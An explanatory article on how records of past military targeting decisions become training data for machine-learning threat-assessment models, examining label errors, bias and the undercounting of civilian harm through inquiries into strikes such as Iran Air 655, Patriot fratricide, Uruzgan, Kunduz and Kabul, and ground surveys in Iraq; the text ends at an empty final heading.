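# Training military targeting and threat-assessment models on past human decisions

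## How past military decisions become training data

Armed forces use software to help find targets and carry out threat assessment, which means judging whether a person, vehicle, aircraft or place is hostile and how dangerous it is. Software that analyses data and gives recommendations, while a person still makes the decision, is a decision-support system.

Militaries have used decision support systems for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large collections of past examples, called training data. People produced many of these examples when analysts marked objects in drone footage,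 officers listed suspected fighters, and staff wrote reports on strikes. A threat score learned from such data may depend almost entirely on people's past decisions, unlike a range calculated by formula.

### A strike and its records

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the American doctrine for choosing and attacking targets. It covers deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance against known targets, and dynamic targeting, which usually happens within the current 24 hours against targets that have just appeared or were not in the day's plan.

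A deliberate strike starts when someone nominates an entity (a building, person, piece of equipment or organisation) as a potential target. Staff then open an electronic target folder of linked pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal information on that entity under its own identification code. Once the folder meets the required standard, the entity goes on a candidate target list.

Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, checking that it is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional. The commander asks for it when a target is at high risk of being mischaracterised or may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. If the agencies express doubt, the commander is not barred from attacking. Next, a board or similar body validates the candidate by comparing it with the commander's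 objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A candidate that passes moves to the joint target list, or to a restricted list if limits apply to how forces may attack it. A separate no-strike list holds legally protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Trained staff also estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property that each proposed weapon would cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) governs this check, and the estimate goes into the target file. The commander then approves a list of targets in order of priority, and tasking orders assign forces and weapons to them. The draft list can be longer than the available forces can handle, so planners draw a cut line across it. A valid target below the line may go unstruck only because there were too few aircraft, and anyone who later mines the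 data can easily mistake this for a decision to spare it.

Before firing, the force must positively identify the target, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as identifying it from observation and analysis of its characteristics. The force can do this through visual recognition, electronic signals or other sensor techniques. In dynamic targeting, staff compress the whole sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They classify a new detection as a potential target, not a target, or unknown, and keep searching if it is unknown. The same general standards of rigour apply as in deliberate targeting, but staff may have less detail on file about the target before the attack. Hurried strikes therefore tend to leave a thinner record of why anyone thought the target was hostile. The engagement itself leaves an order, mission reports and any sensor recordings.

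After a strike, the military carries out a battle damage assessment. Analysts first check whether the weapon hit and make an initial estimate of the damage. A fuller assessment covers how well the munition worked, what collateral damage it did and whether to attack again. If someone reports that the strike harmed civilians, the military may also carry out a civilian casualty assessment, in which it judges for itself whether the report is credible. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) set policy and procedures for limiting civilian harm and responding to it.

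Militaries produce all of this paperwork to run campaigns. To turn it into training data, an engineer has to decide what counts as one example (a vehicle, a person, a strike), which recorded facts to give the model, and which field to treat as the right answer. The facts must be ones that staff had before they made the decision, or the model will learn from information it cannot have when it is used.

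### How a model learns from examples

Supervised learning is the most direct way to train a model on records of past military decisions. Each training example pairs an input with a label. The input is the kind of data the model will receive in use, such as an image of a truck or a month of phone records. The label is the answer attached to that input, such as "hostile" or "no civilian harm".

The model *f* is a formula with many adjustable numbers, *w*, that turns an input *x* into a score, often between 0 and 1. During training, a program compares each score with the input's label *y* and adjusts *w* slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this across the whole collection many times. The aim is to make the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) as small as possible, where *L* measures how far the score is from the label. This calculation does not check whether the labels are correct, so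 if an analyst labeled a picture of a farmer "hostile", training raises the score for similar pictures.

To act on scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive finding. A civilian vehicle that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a hostile one that scores below it is a false negative. Precision is the share of positive findings that are correct.

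Some invented figures show how these pull against each other. Suppose a model scores 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 belong to an armed group.

| Threshold | Hostile vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Hostile vehicles missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| Low | 19 | 147 | 1 | 11% |

At the middle threshold, the model clears 95% of civilian vehicles, but three in every four vehicles it flags are still civilian because civilian vehicles outnumber hostile ones 49 to 1. No threshold prevents the model from both flagging civilian vehicles and missing hostile ones, so choosing a threshold means deciding which error is worse.

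The figures in the table depend on somebody knowing which 20 vehicles are hostile. In practice, testers usually calculate precision by comparing the model's findings with labels on examples they held back from training. If those labels are analysts' opinions, a precision of 90% means that analysts agreed with nine in ten of the model's findings, and the analysts may have been wrong about some of those.

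### Decisions, judgments and outcomes

Engineers could use a strike file to label the same footage with a decision ("strike approved"), a judgment ("assessed hostile"), or an outcome ("civilian killed").

In a hypothetical case, a drone crew follows a grey pickup whose driver stops behind a workshop and loads several long metal tubes. An informant has reported a rocket team in the district, and an analyst assesses the driver as hostile. The commander approves a strike that destroys the pickup and kills the driver, and a month later investigators establish that he was a plumber.

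Suppose analysts assess a plumber's pickup in video footage as hostile, a commander approves a strike, and the strike kills a civilian. The footage can be labeled with the decision ("strike approved"), the judgment ("assessed hostile") or the outcome ("civilian killed"). A model trained on decisions learns to predict what commanders approve, and one trained on judgments learns to predict what analysts call hostile. For both models, the footage is an example of what to look for, while for a model trained on outcomes it is an example of a strike that went wrong.

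The labels can diverge in other ways if the story changes slightly. If there were a clinic next to the workshop, the commander might refuse the strike because of the expected harm to patients. The decision label would then be "not approved", while the judgment label would still be "hostile". There would be no strike outcome to record, and perhaps nobody would ever learn that the driver was a plumber. If instead the driver did belong to the rocket team but the explosion killed a passer-by, the outcome label would still be "civilian killed", even though the analyst had identified the driver correctly. An outcome label needs to record who died and whether that person was the target, so that misidentifying a target can be distinguished from killing a bystander.

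Outcomes lie closest to the facts of the three kinds of label, which makes them look like the best, but establishing them still takes human judgment. InterAction (2022), an alliance of aid organisations, called in its recommendations on US policy for a plan to review past cases of civilian harm that officials may have "prematurely or falsely dismissed". A field that reads "no civilian harm" may record only that an assessor did not find a report of harm credible.

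### Three routes into a model

Labelled images are the most familiar route. Annotators mark and name the objects in footage, and a model learns to do the same. Project Maven, the US programme best known for analysing drone video, began this way. A second person can check the label "pickup" by looking at the picture again, but "hostile" is harder to check because the evidence for it usually lies outside the frame, in an informant's report or an intercepted call.

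Past decisions also become training data through lists of suspected people. The names on a list become the positive examples, and a model scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them, which is reportedly how the Israeli system Lavender works. Each name reflects an earlier judgment, but the label "member" doesn't show whether the evidence for that judgment was strong or weak. In a 2024 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, military AI researchers Bode and Bhila argued that the data behind "kill lists" contain labels for the characteristics that supposedly mark out a terrorist suspect, and that these labels are likely to carry racial and identity stereotypes. They gave the possible example of a system built on the assumption that any devout Muslim is an extremist.

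Human judgment is harder to see in written reports. Target folders, intelligence summaries and mission reports mix facts with the writer's reasoning, and the writer has chosen what to include. A language model can be trained on these documents or given them later to summarise. If it is given them later, the judgment is in the input, so correcting the labels in the training data would not remove it.

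### Errors and biases

Misidentification is mistaking a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly force for an enemy. Confirmation bias is reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. InterAction listed both among the "persistent and well-documented issues" that lead to civilian harm. Confirmation bias can cause misidentification, as when an analyst who expects a rocket team sees rocket tubes in a load of pipes, but so can a blurred image or a wrong address. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt. It can shape the labels for the next model if officers approve what the current one recommends.

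In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) found no agreed definition of "bias" among experts or governments. Some writers use the word neutrally for any skew in how a system performs, so that a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London. Others use it only for skews that treat groups of people unfairly, and the governments that have raised the subject mostly share that concern. Both senses matter for strike records. A model that mistakes pipes for rockets is biased in the first sense whoever is carrying them, and in the second sense as well if analysts made the mistake mainly about men of one ethnic group.

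Bode and Bhila focus mainly on unfairness and classify bias by its source. Preexisting bias lies in social institutions, practices and attitudes, and enters the system through the data. Technical bias comes from technical constraints or considerations in building the system. Emergent bias appears when particular users work with the system in a particular setting. Bode and Bhila trace all three types across four stages of a system's life.

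| Stage | Bias at work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | Preexisting | Some groups appear too often or too rarely; developers discard data points they consider unimportant |
| Design and development | Preexisting and technical | Annotators' unconscious habits; categories that are too rough; poor recognition of rare classes |
| Use | Preexisting, technical and emergent | Users trust the output without question; repeated findings about one neighbourhood reinforce themselves |
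| Review after use | Whatever nobody has corrected | Biased outputs become data for later decisions |

Blanchard and Bruun divide the sources of bias in nearly the same way, into society, development and use, though they regard society as the ultimate source of all bias. Their targeting example is a system meant to recognise protected buildings. If its developers treat Western architectural styles, such as those of churches, as representative of civilian buildings everywhere, the system may fail to recognise protected buildings elsewhere.

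Investigators can use these schemes to decide where to look for bias, but not to measure how much bias any fielded system has. Bode and Bhila point out that military data sets and the assumptions inside them are not transparent. Some errors could also fall into more than one category, depending on when they are made. The analyst's mistake about the plumber counts as preexisting because it was in the file before any engineer opened it. If an annotator had made the same mistake while labelling footage for training, it would belong to design and development. Developers can have footage labelled again, but the analyst's mistake will be found only if somebody goes back to the evidence behind the strike.

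## Errors that inquiries found in past strikes

Investigators have re-examined the evidence in a small number of cases where American forces killed civilians or allies by mistake. Five of the best documented are the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner in 1988, the destruction of two friendly aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, and the strikes on a convoy in Uruzgan in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and a car in Kabul in 2021. The inquiries let outsiders compare what a crew thought it saw with what was there. However, these cases are not a representative sample of strikes, since inquiries on this scale tend to follow deaths that are hard to overlook.

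### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. According to ADST (2014), an American association for diplomatic history, the ship's operators mistook the plane's signals for those of an F-14A Tomcat fighter preparing to attack. The ship challenged the plane by radio several times and got no answer. It then fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the plane.

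The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had described a plane outside its air corridor, diving at more than 500 miles per hour from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Fogarty found that the plane was inside the corridor at 10,000 feet, climbing and flying at no more than 475 miles per hour. Its transponder, which answers radar with an identifying code, had been sending a civilian code, not a military one.

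The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the climb, which contradicted the crew's reading. Fogarty's explanation was largely psychological. After one operator reported a momentary military code, some of the crew were convinced that they faced an F-14. Fogarty thought they had then distorted the incoming data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". He called this "scenario fulfillment", which is close to what later inquiries called confirmation bias.

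### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. According to a Fox News report on a summary of the official review, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq. They also shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew. A Patriot radar wrongly tracked a third friendly fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft among the eleven targets shot down.

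In both fatal cases, an aircraft was mistaken for a missile. The battery's software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the American F/A-18 appeared to be a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that crews could not combine their own radar picture with data from other sensors. Army officers also blamed training, in a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). They said the Army had trained Patriot control officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to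 track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The officers also wanted controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft.

The Patriot losses look more like automation bias than confirmation bias, because the machine made the first misidentification and the crews lacked the training and information to overrule it.

### The Uruzgan convoy, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American special forces were operating near the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, when three vehicles carrying 30 civilians came into view. According to the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, the soldiers mistook the civilians for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles and sent reports to the ground commander. Helicopters then attacked the convoy. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010)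 put the death toll at up to 23.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" for letting the situation develop for several hours. Some of the pressure to strike came from the aircraft overhead. According to a timed reconstruction in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned at 5:31 a.m. that he could stay only five more minutes unless he received a fire mission. The gunship left without firing, and the helicopters attacked later that morning.

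McHale found that the main fault lay in the information the ground commander received. According to the military's news service, DVIDS, he found that the drone crew made inaccurate reports and "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. He also found that command posts in Afghanistan did not give the commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles posed no threat. The commander did not clearly understand who was in them or which way they were heading. Video analysts had reported children near the vehicles, yet the commander came to believe that all the passengers were men of fighting age. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers and ordered a review of counterinsurgency training.

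The radio log and the commander's report described the convoy as hostile, with few signs that anyone had doubted it. A training set built from either record would leave out most of the doubts, which the video analysts had expressed in their messages.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners in Kunduz. Its intended target was a Taliban-controlled building, but it fired for about 30 minutes on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders), some 400 metres away. The organisation counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

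U.S. Central Command's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike. CENTCOM Summary Memo* explains why the gunship fired on the hospital. The crew took off at short notice, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. A fault in flight then cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. After someone on the ground fired a missile at it, the gunship moved several miles away, which made its targeting equipment less accurate. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the sensors pointed at open ground, so they looked for the nearest large building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital.

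American forces already had evidence against that choice. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack, and that hospital staff telephoned and emailed American officers during it. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the people involved did not know they were striking a medical facility. His investigators blamed a combination of human errors, faulty procedures and broken equipment, made worse by fatigue and the pace of operations.

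### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

Two official inquiries examined the Kabul strike. Central Command finished the first a week and a half after the strike but did not publish it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages of its records, which The New York Times obtained after suing for them. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, conducted the second inquiry and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His report is classified, but he briefed reporters and released a one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (U.S. Air Force Inspector General, 2021; "CIVCAS" stands for civilian casualties).

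On 26 August, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. On 29 August, intelligence reports warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was about to attack the airport again. The reports mentioned possible suicide bombers, a vehicle carrying "rockets on timers", and a white Toyota Corolla, the most common car model in Afghanistan.

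Analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an ISIS-K compound, and aircraft followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer with a California-based aid group. Khan's account and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* let readers compare the analysts' interpretations with the facts.

| What analysts saw | What they took it for | What it was |
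|---|---|---|
| The car stopping at a building | A visit to an ISIS-K compound | Ahmadi picking up a laptop at his boss's home |
| A laptop bag changing hands | A match with intelligence on the 26 August bombing | His employer's laptop |
| Men loading containers with care | Explosives | Water for his family |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | An ISIS-K technique for avoiding cameras | Errands, and lifts for colleagues |
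| A man in the courtyard where the car parked | A fellow combatant | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Probably a propane or gas tank |

Each interpretation depended on earlier ones. Analysts concluded that a package held explosives from its size and the "careful handling", but people also handle water and laptops carefully. When the car pulled into a walled courtyard about a mile from the airport, one official judged the house to be a "likely staging location". He told investigators that this was largely because one person shut the gate right after the car entered and another ran in the courtyard.

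Several facts suggested that the car was not a threat. It had dropped off passengers, entered a shopping mall's garage and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. It had also stopped at the aid group's office, which the team running the strike did not recognise. One witness told investigators that, according to new intelligence, the airport attack had been postponed to the next day, but the team feared losing the car. They expected the high walls to shield pedestrians outside, and fired a Hellfire missile.

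The missile killed three men and seven children. Said found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though he told reporters that this was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He later told The New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before launch. The operators of a CIA drone that was also filming saw children, but their warning did not reach the strike team in time.

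Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties in the video. Within three hours, analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame assessed that the strike had killed three children, and an officer told the two top commanders in the country. But U.S. Central Command (2021) publicly announced that it had eliminated "an imminent ISIS-K threat", and cited secondary explosions as evidence. Later that day it said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "righteous". The military acknowledged the ten civilian deaths on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its own investigation.

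Said attributed the deaths to confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and "execution errors", which his summary does not list. On confirmation bias, he said the team could read the intelligence as a sign that this was the wanted car, but could equally have read it as benign. He found no breach of the law of war and called the strike "an honest mistake", because the team's conclusions were "not unreasonable" given what it knew. He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians.

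The original intelligence was at least partly right. The day after the strike, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the supposed compound where the surveillance had begun. Said told reporters that his investigators believed there had been a real Corolla of interest, and that American forces never tracked it.

### Was Kabul a unique case?

The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reported that Said called the strike "unique" among the thousands that American forces had carried out. The team was working during a withdrawal, expected another bombing at any moment, and had only hours to decide. In many other strikes, drone operators had long enough to study a suspect's "pattern of life" in detail. Said warned against drawing conclusions from this strike about the drone programme as a whole.

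Some of his critics partly agree. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that people who expect a car bomb and have little time will take "all types of mental shortcuts". But he added that investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes its security director, Daphne Eviatar, calling the affair "an old story".

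Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths, provides more detailed support for the critics. It has been reviewing more than a thousand declassified American assessments from the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and has published some that resemble the Kabul case. In Ramadi in November 2015, an observer saw a man dragging "an unknown heavy object". The strike killed a child, and when reviewers replayed the video on a 62-inch television, they saw that the object was a small person. In Raqqa in December 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians. In May 2017, a strike prompted by a car's speed killed two civilians, whom officials soon identified from the footage as children. The New York Times used the same archive to report a case in Mosul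 in early 2017, when an aircraft struck what its crew believed was a car bomb. The car was carrying a family of four fleeing the fighting, and the strike killed them and three other civilians.

Airwars picked these examples because they resembled Kabul, so they cannot show how common such errors are, but they weaken the argument that Kabul's unusual circumstances caused the errors there. The observers in Raqqa had six hours and the commander in Uruzgan had several hours, and neither was expecting a bombing at an airport during an evacuation. Analysts had mistaken harmless objects and ordinary driving for threats before Kabul, although Said may well be right that no other strike took place under quite the same pressure.

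### Which causes would leave a pattern in the data

A model learns an error when the error correlates with something in the input. If analysts often label men carrying water containers as hostile, a model can learn to give high scores to men carrying containers. If a radio fails during one attack, the failure doesn't show in the image of the target, so the wrong label acts as random noise in the training data. The inquiries did not examine training data, so classifying the errors this way is an inference from the causes they named.

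| Cause | Where it occurred | Likely trace in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a harmless object as a weapon or explosives | Kabul, Ramadi, Raqqa | Patterned: similar objects receive the same wrong label |
| Reading ordinary driving as hostile | Kabul, the May 2017 strike | Patterned: speed or frequent stops go with "hostile" |
| Treating a suspect's companions as fighters | Kabul | Patterned: one wrong label produces others |
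| Taking a secondary explosion as proof | Kabul | Patterned: fuel or gas tanks confirm wrong labels |
| Overlooking children | Uruzgan, Kabul | Patterned: too few labels for small or partly hidden people |
| A fixed software rule that confuses aircraft with missiles | Patriot | Patterned, if engineers use the system's own classifications as labels |
| A failed data link or a missing no-strike list | Kunduz | None visible in the image |
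| A warning that arrives too late | Kabul | None visible in the image |

A secondary explosion can be a misleading training label, even though it looks like an observed outcome. An engineer who distrusts analysts' opinions might prefer to train on what happened after the missile hit, and count a large fireball as confirmation that a car held explosives. In Kabul, that rule would have labeled a mistaken strike as correct. The Central Command investigators found that experts disagreed about the fireball, and called its source inconclusive.

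Some causes are harder to classify as random or systematic. The Vincennes crew read a climbing plane as a diving one, and a single misreading under stress leaves no pattern in the training data. But Fogarty attributed the error to the crew interpreting the data to fit what they expected. If crews did that regularly during firefights, "hostile" labels would cluster at the times and places of fighting, whatever the aircraft were doing.

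A permanent communications failure can also produce a pattern of errors. Patriot controllers who could never speak directly to pilots lacked the same information in every engagement, so their errors would tend to involve aircraft that a radio call would have cleared. Even a single communications failure can keep a patterned error from being caught. In Kabul, the late CIA warning did not cause anyone to mistake water for explosives, but an earlier one might have stopped the strike, which killed ten people.

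### The five cases as training examples

Suppose an engineer had copied each case into a training set soon after it happened, and again once the inquiry was over.

| Case | Input | Label before the inquiry | Label after the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Radar track and transponder codes | Hostile F-14 | Civilian airliner; 290 killed |
| Patriot | Radar tracks of two aircraft | Hostile missiles | Friendly aircraft; 3 crew killed |
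| Uruzgan | Drone video of three vehicles | Taliban force | Civilian convoy; up to 23 killed |
| Kunduz | Gunship's view of a large building | Taliban-held building | Hospital; 42 killed |
| Kabul | Eight hours of drone video | ISIS-K vehicle carrying explosives | Aid worker's car; 10 civilians killed |

The Vincennes and Patriot tracks need only new labels. The recorded Vincennes track was accurate, but the rule that misclassified the Patriot tracks would keep mislabelling others until someone changed the software. In the Kunduz case, the label "Taliban-held" was correct for the intended target, so the engineer would have to attach it to a picture of that building and label the hospital separately. The Uruzgan video needs both the analysts' sightings of children and a new label for the vehicles, or the model will still have no example of what the drone crew discounted.

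The Kabul strike records would take the most work to correct. The outcome label depends on when the engineer copied it and from which file. It would be three dead children in an internal assessment from the afternoon of the strike, "no indications" of civilian casualties in a public statement from that evening, and ten dead civilians in a record from after 17 September. The written reports would need correcting too, because the phrase "gingerly loaded" would give a language model the analyst's suspicion along with the observation. The corrected set would still lack an example of the car the team was looking for, because nobody had followed it.

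## What strike records leave out or record wrongly

An official inquiry can correct the file on one strike, but a model would train on thousands of files, and few of those strikes get an inquiry. To measure how accurate the files are overall, someone has to visit the places that aircraft hit, including those nobody has complained about. Journalists did this during the American-led coalition's air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014.

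### A survey on the ground

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes visits to the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. Its best-known figure comes from a narrower set of 103 sites, covering all the airstrikes Khan and Gopal could identify during Islamic State's rule in three areas of Nineveh province: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul.

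They went door to door and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes, leaving out damage from ground fighting, artillery and demolition. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived. They checked every reported death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

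The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so the reporters, Khan and Gopal, also had to work out who had carried out each strike. US Air Force analysts compared the 103 sites with the coalition's log and classed a strike as probably the coalition's if the log recorded one within 50 metres of the site. Khan and Gopal repeated the count with a limit of 600 metres.

| Strikes counted | Number | Killed civilians | Share |
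|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed, within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Surveyed, within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Coalition's own figures for all of Iraq | Over 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% |

The two reporters' figure of one strike in five is 31 times the coalition's rate of one in 157. The coalition's rate covers the whole country, although Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the reporters, describes the 31-fold difference as the gap "in the survey areas". The gap within those areas was wider, because the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths that the reporters found within 50 metres of its logged strikes.

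The survey covered few strikes, and they were not a random sample of the campaign. Six in 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 37%, though even 10% would be about 15 times the coalition's figure. The choice of places could have pushed the rate either way. The survey left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths of the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the authority to call them in. Gopal also told Airwars that the coalition had better informants in this area than in Anbar province. But all three areas were built-up, and a bomb is more likely to kill civilians on a town street than in open country. A survey of the whole campaign might have found a rate well above or below 20%, but 0.6% could be right only if these three areas were extremely unusual.

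The coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, argued in 2017 that critics inflated civilian deaths because they relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". That objection is stronger against groups that monitor a war from abroad than against a door-to-door survey. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would require combining what the military saw from the air with interviews on the ground.

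### Gaps in the strike log

When coalition staff receive a report of civilian deaths, they first look for a matching strike in the log. Khan and Gopal found strikes in Qaiyara that were missing from the log, although an Air Force captain who assessed such reports told them that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. The nearest logged strike to the water-sanitation plant was 600 metres away, yet the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The nearest logged strike to the main bridge was on a truck 150 metres away, but a coalition video showed a direct hit on the bridge. A spokesman explained that aircraft had carried out several strikes within an hour and that the log included only one of them.

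An engineer who matched this log to satellite images by coordinates would have no example of the bridge and might attach the plant's label to whatever stood 600 metres away.

The log was also unreliable in the case of Basim Razzo, an account manager in Mosul. In September 2015 the coalition bombed his house and his brother's next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It posted a video of the strike with a caption describing a car-bomb factory, although its intelligence had identified the houses as an Islamic State headquarters. A month later an internal assessment found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left them out of its public count because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". When the reporters asked about the strike a year later, a press officer said the log had nothing for that date.

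The case for the strike had rested partly on 95 minutes of drone footage. Analysts saw no weapons, but noted that Islamic State fighters didn't display them openly. They saw men opening a gate, which they thought was consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but under Islamic State women rarely left the house, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. The military's investigators concluded that the targeting process "remains sound". They could not review the footage because an equipment error had destroyed it. An engineer could now correct the label but would have no video to attach it to.

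### The civilian casualty files

The New York Times later sued for the military's civilian casualty assessments. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Staff open an assessment only when someone reports possible harm, so these files cannot be used to calculate how often strikes harm civilians. Assessors judged 216 of the reports credible, or about one in six, meaning the strike had "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

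They rejected more than half of the rest because they found either no matching strike in the log or too many possible matches and too little detail to choose between them. About a quarter lacked basic information, such as a specific location or a date within 48 hours. Most reports never reached video review. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, said investigators may be unable to visit a site in hostile territory.

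Some of the rejected reports were true. An officer closed a report of deaths at a funeral in western Mosul after searching for strikes near the closest cemetery. The mourners had gathered at the family's home, and Khan found that the bomb killed 11 people there. In another part of the city, assessors watched 82 seconds of video recorded after a strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. More than three years later, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed 16 people.

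Khan's team visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. The causes they found differed from those in the files.

| | Military's files | Sites the reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification played a part | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents |
| Staff failed to detect civilians | About 20% of cases | 37% of credible cases |
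| Children among the dead or injured | 27% of cases | 62% of cases |

The two percentages for misidentification have different denominators. The 4% appears to be a share of the 216 credible cases, which would be about nine cases. The 17% is a share of incidents at sites that the reporters did not choose at random, and the military had rejected reports of some of those incidents. The figures therefore don't prove that the military overlooks three in every four misidentifications, though there is good reason to expect it to overlook many.

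Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague wrote in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs that, with few troops on the ground, one should expect "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications in U.S. military reports". A crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will report dead fighters, and nothing in its report will prompt anyone to look again. If a passer-by walks into view after the missile has left the aircraft, the crew can see the problem on the screen. More than half of the credible cases involved someone entering the target area like this, though these cases made up only 10% of acknowledged casualties. A model trained on these files to predict civilian harm would learn a lot about passers-by but very little about mistaken identity.

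Even when assessors accepted that civilians had died, they often recorded too few. In the credible cases that did not begin with an investigation by journalists or aid groups, Khan found nearly twice as many casualties as the military had. In July 2016 a task force bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 fighters killed. Military investigators later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan's team documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers, and survivors said Islamic State had not been near the houses.

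Urban said that the military's numbers do not always match those of outside groups and may change over time, but that this does not make its efforts any less sincere. The forms make it hard to learn from errors because they have no boxes for the specific factors behind a fatal mistake, and the few spaces for causes or lessons are mostly empty or redacted. Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022) reports that an independent review by the research organisation RAND concluded that the military had not acknowledged past mistakes or shared them among drone operators.

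### Who counts as an enemy after death

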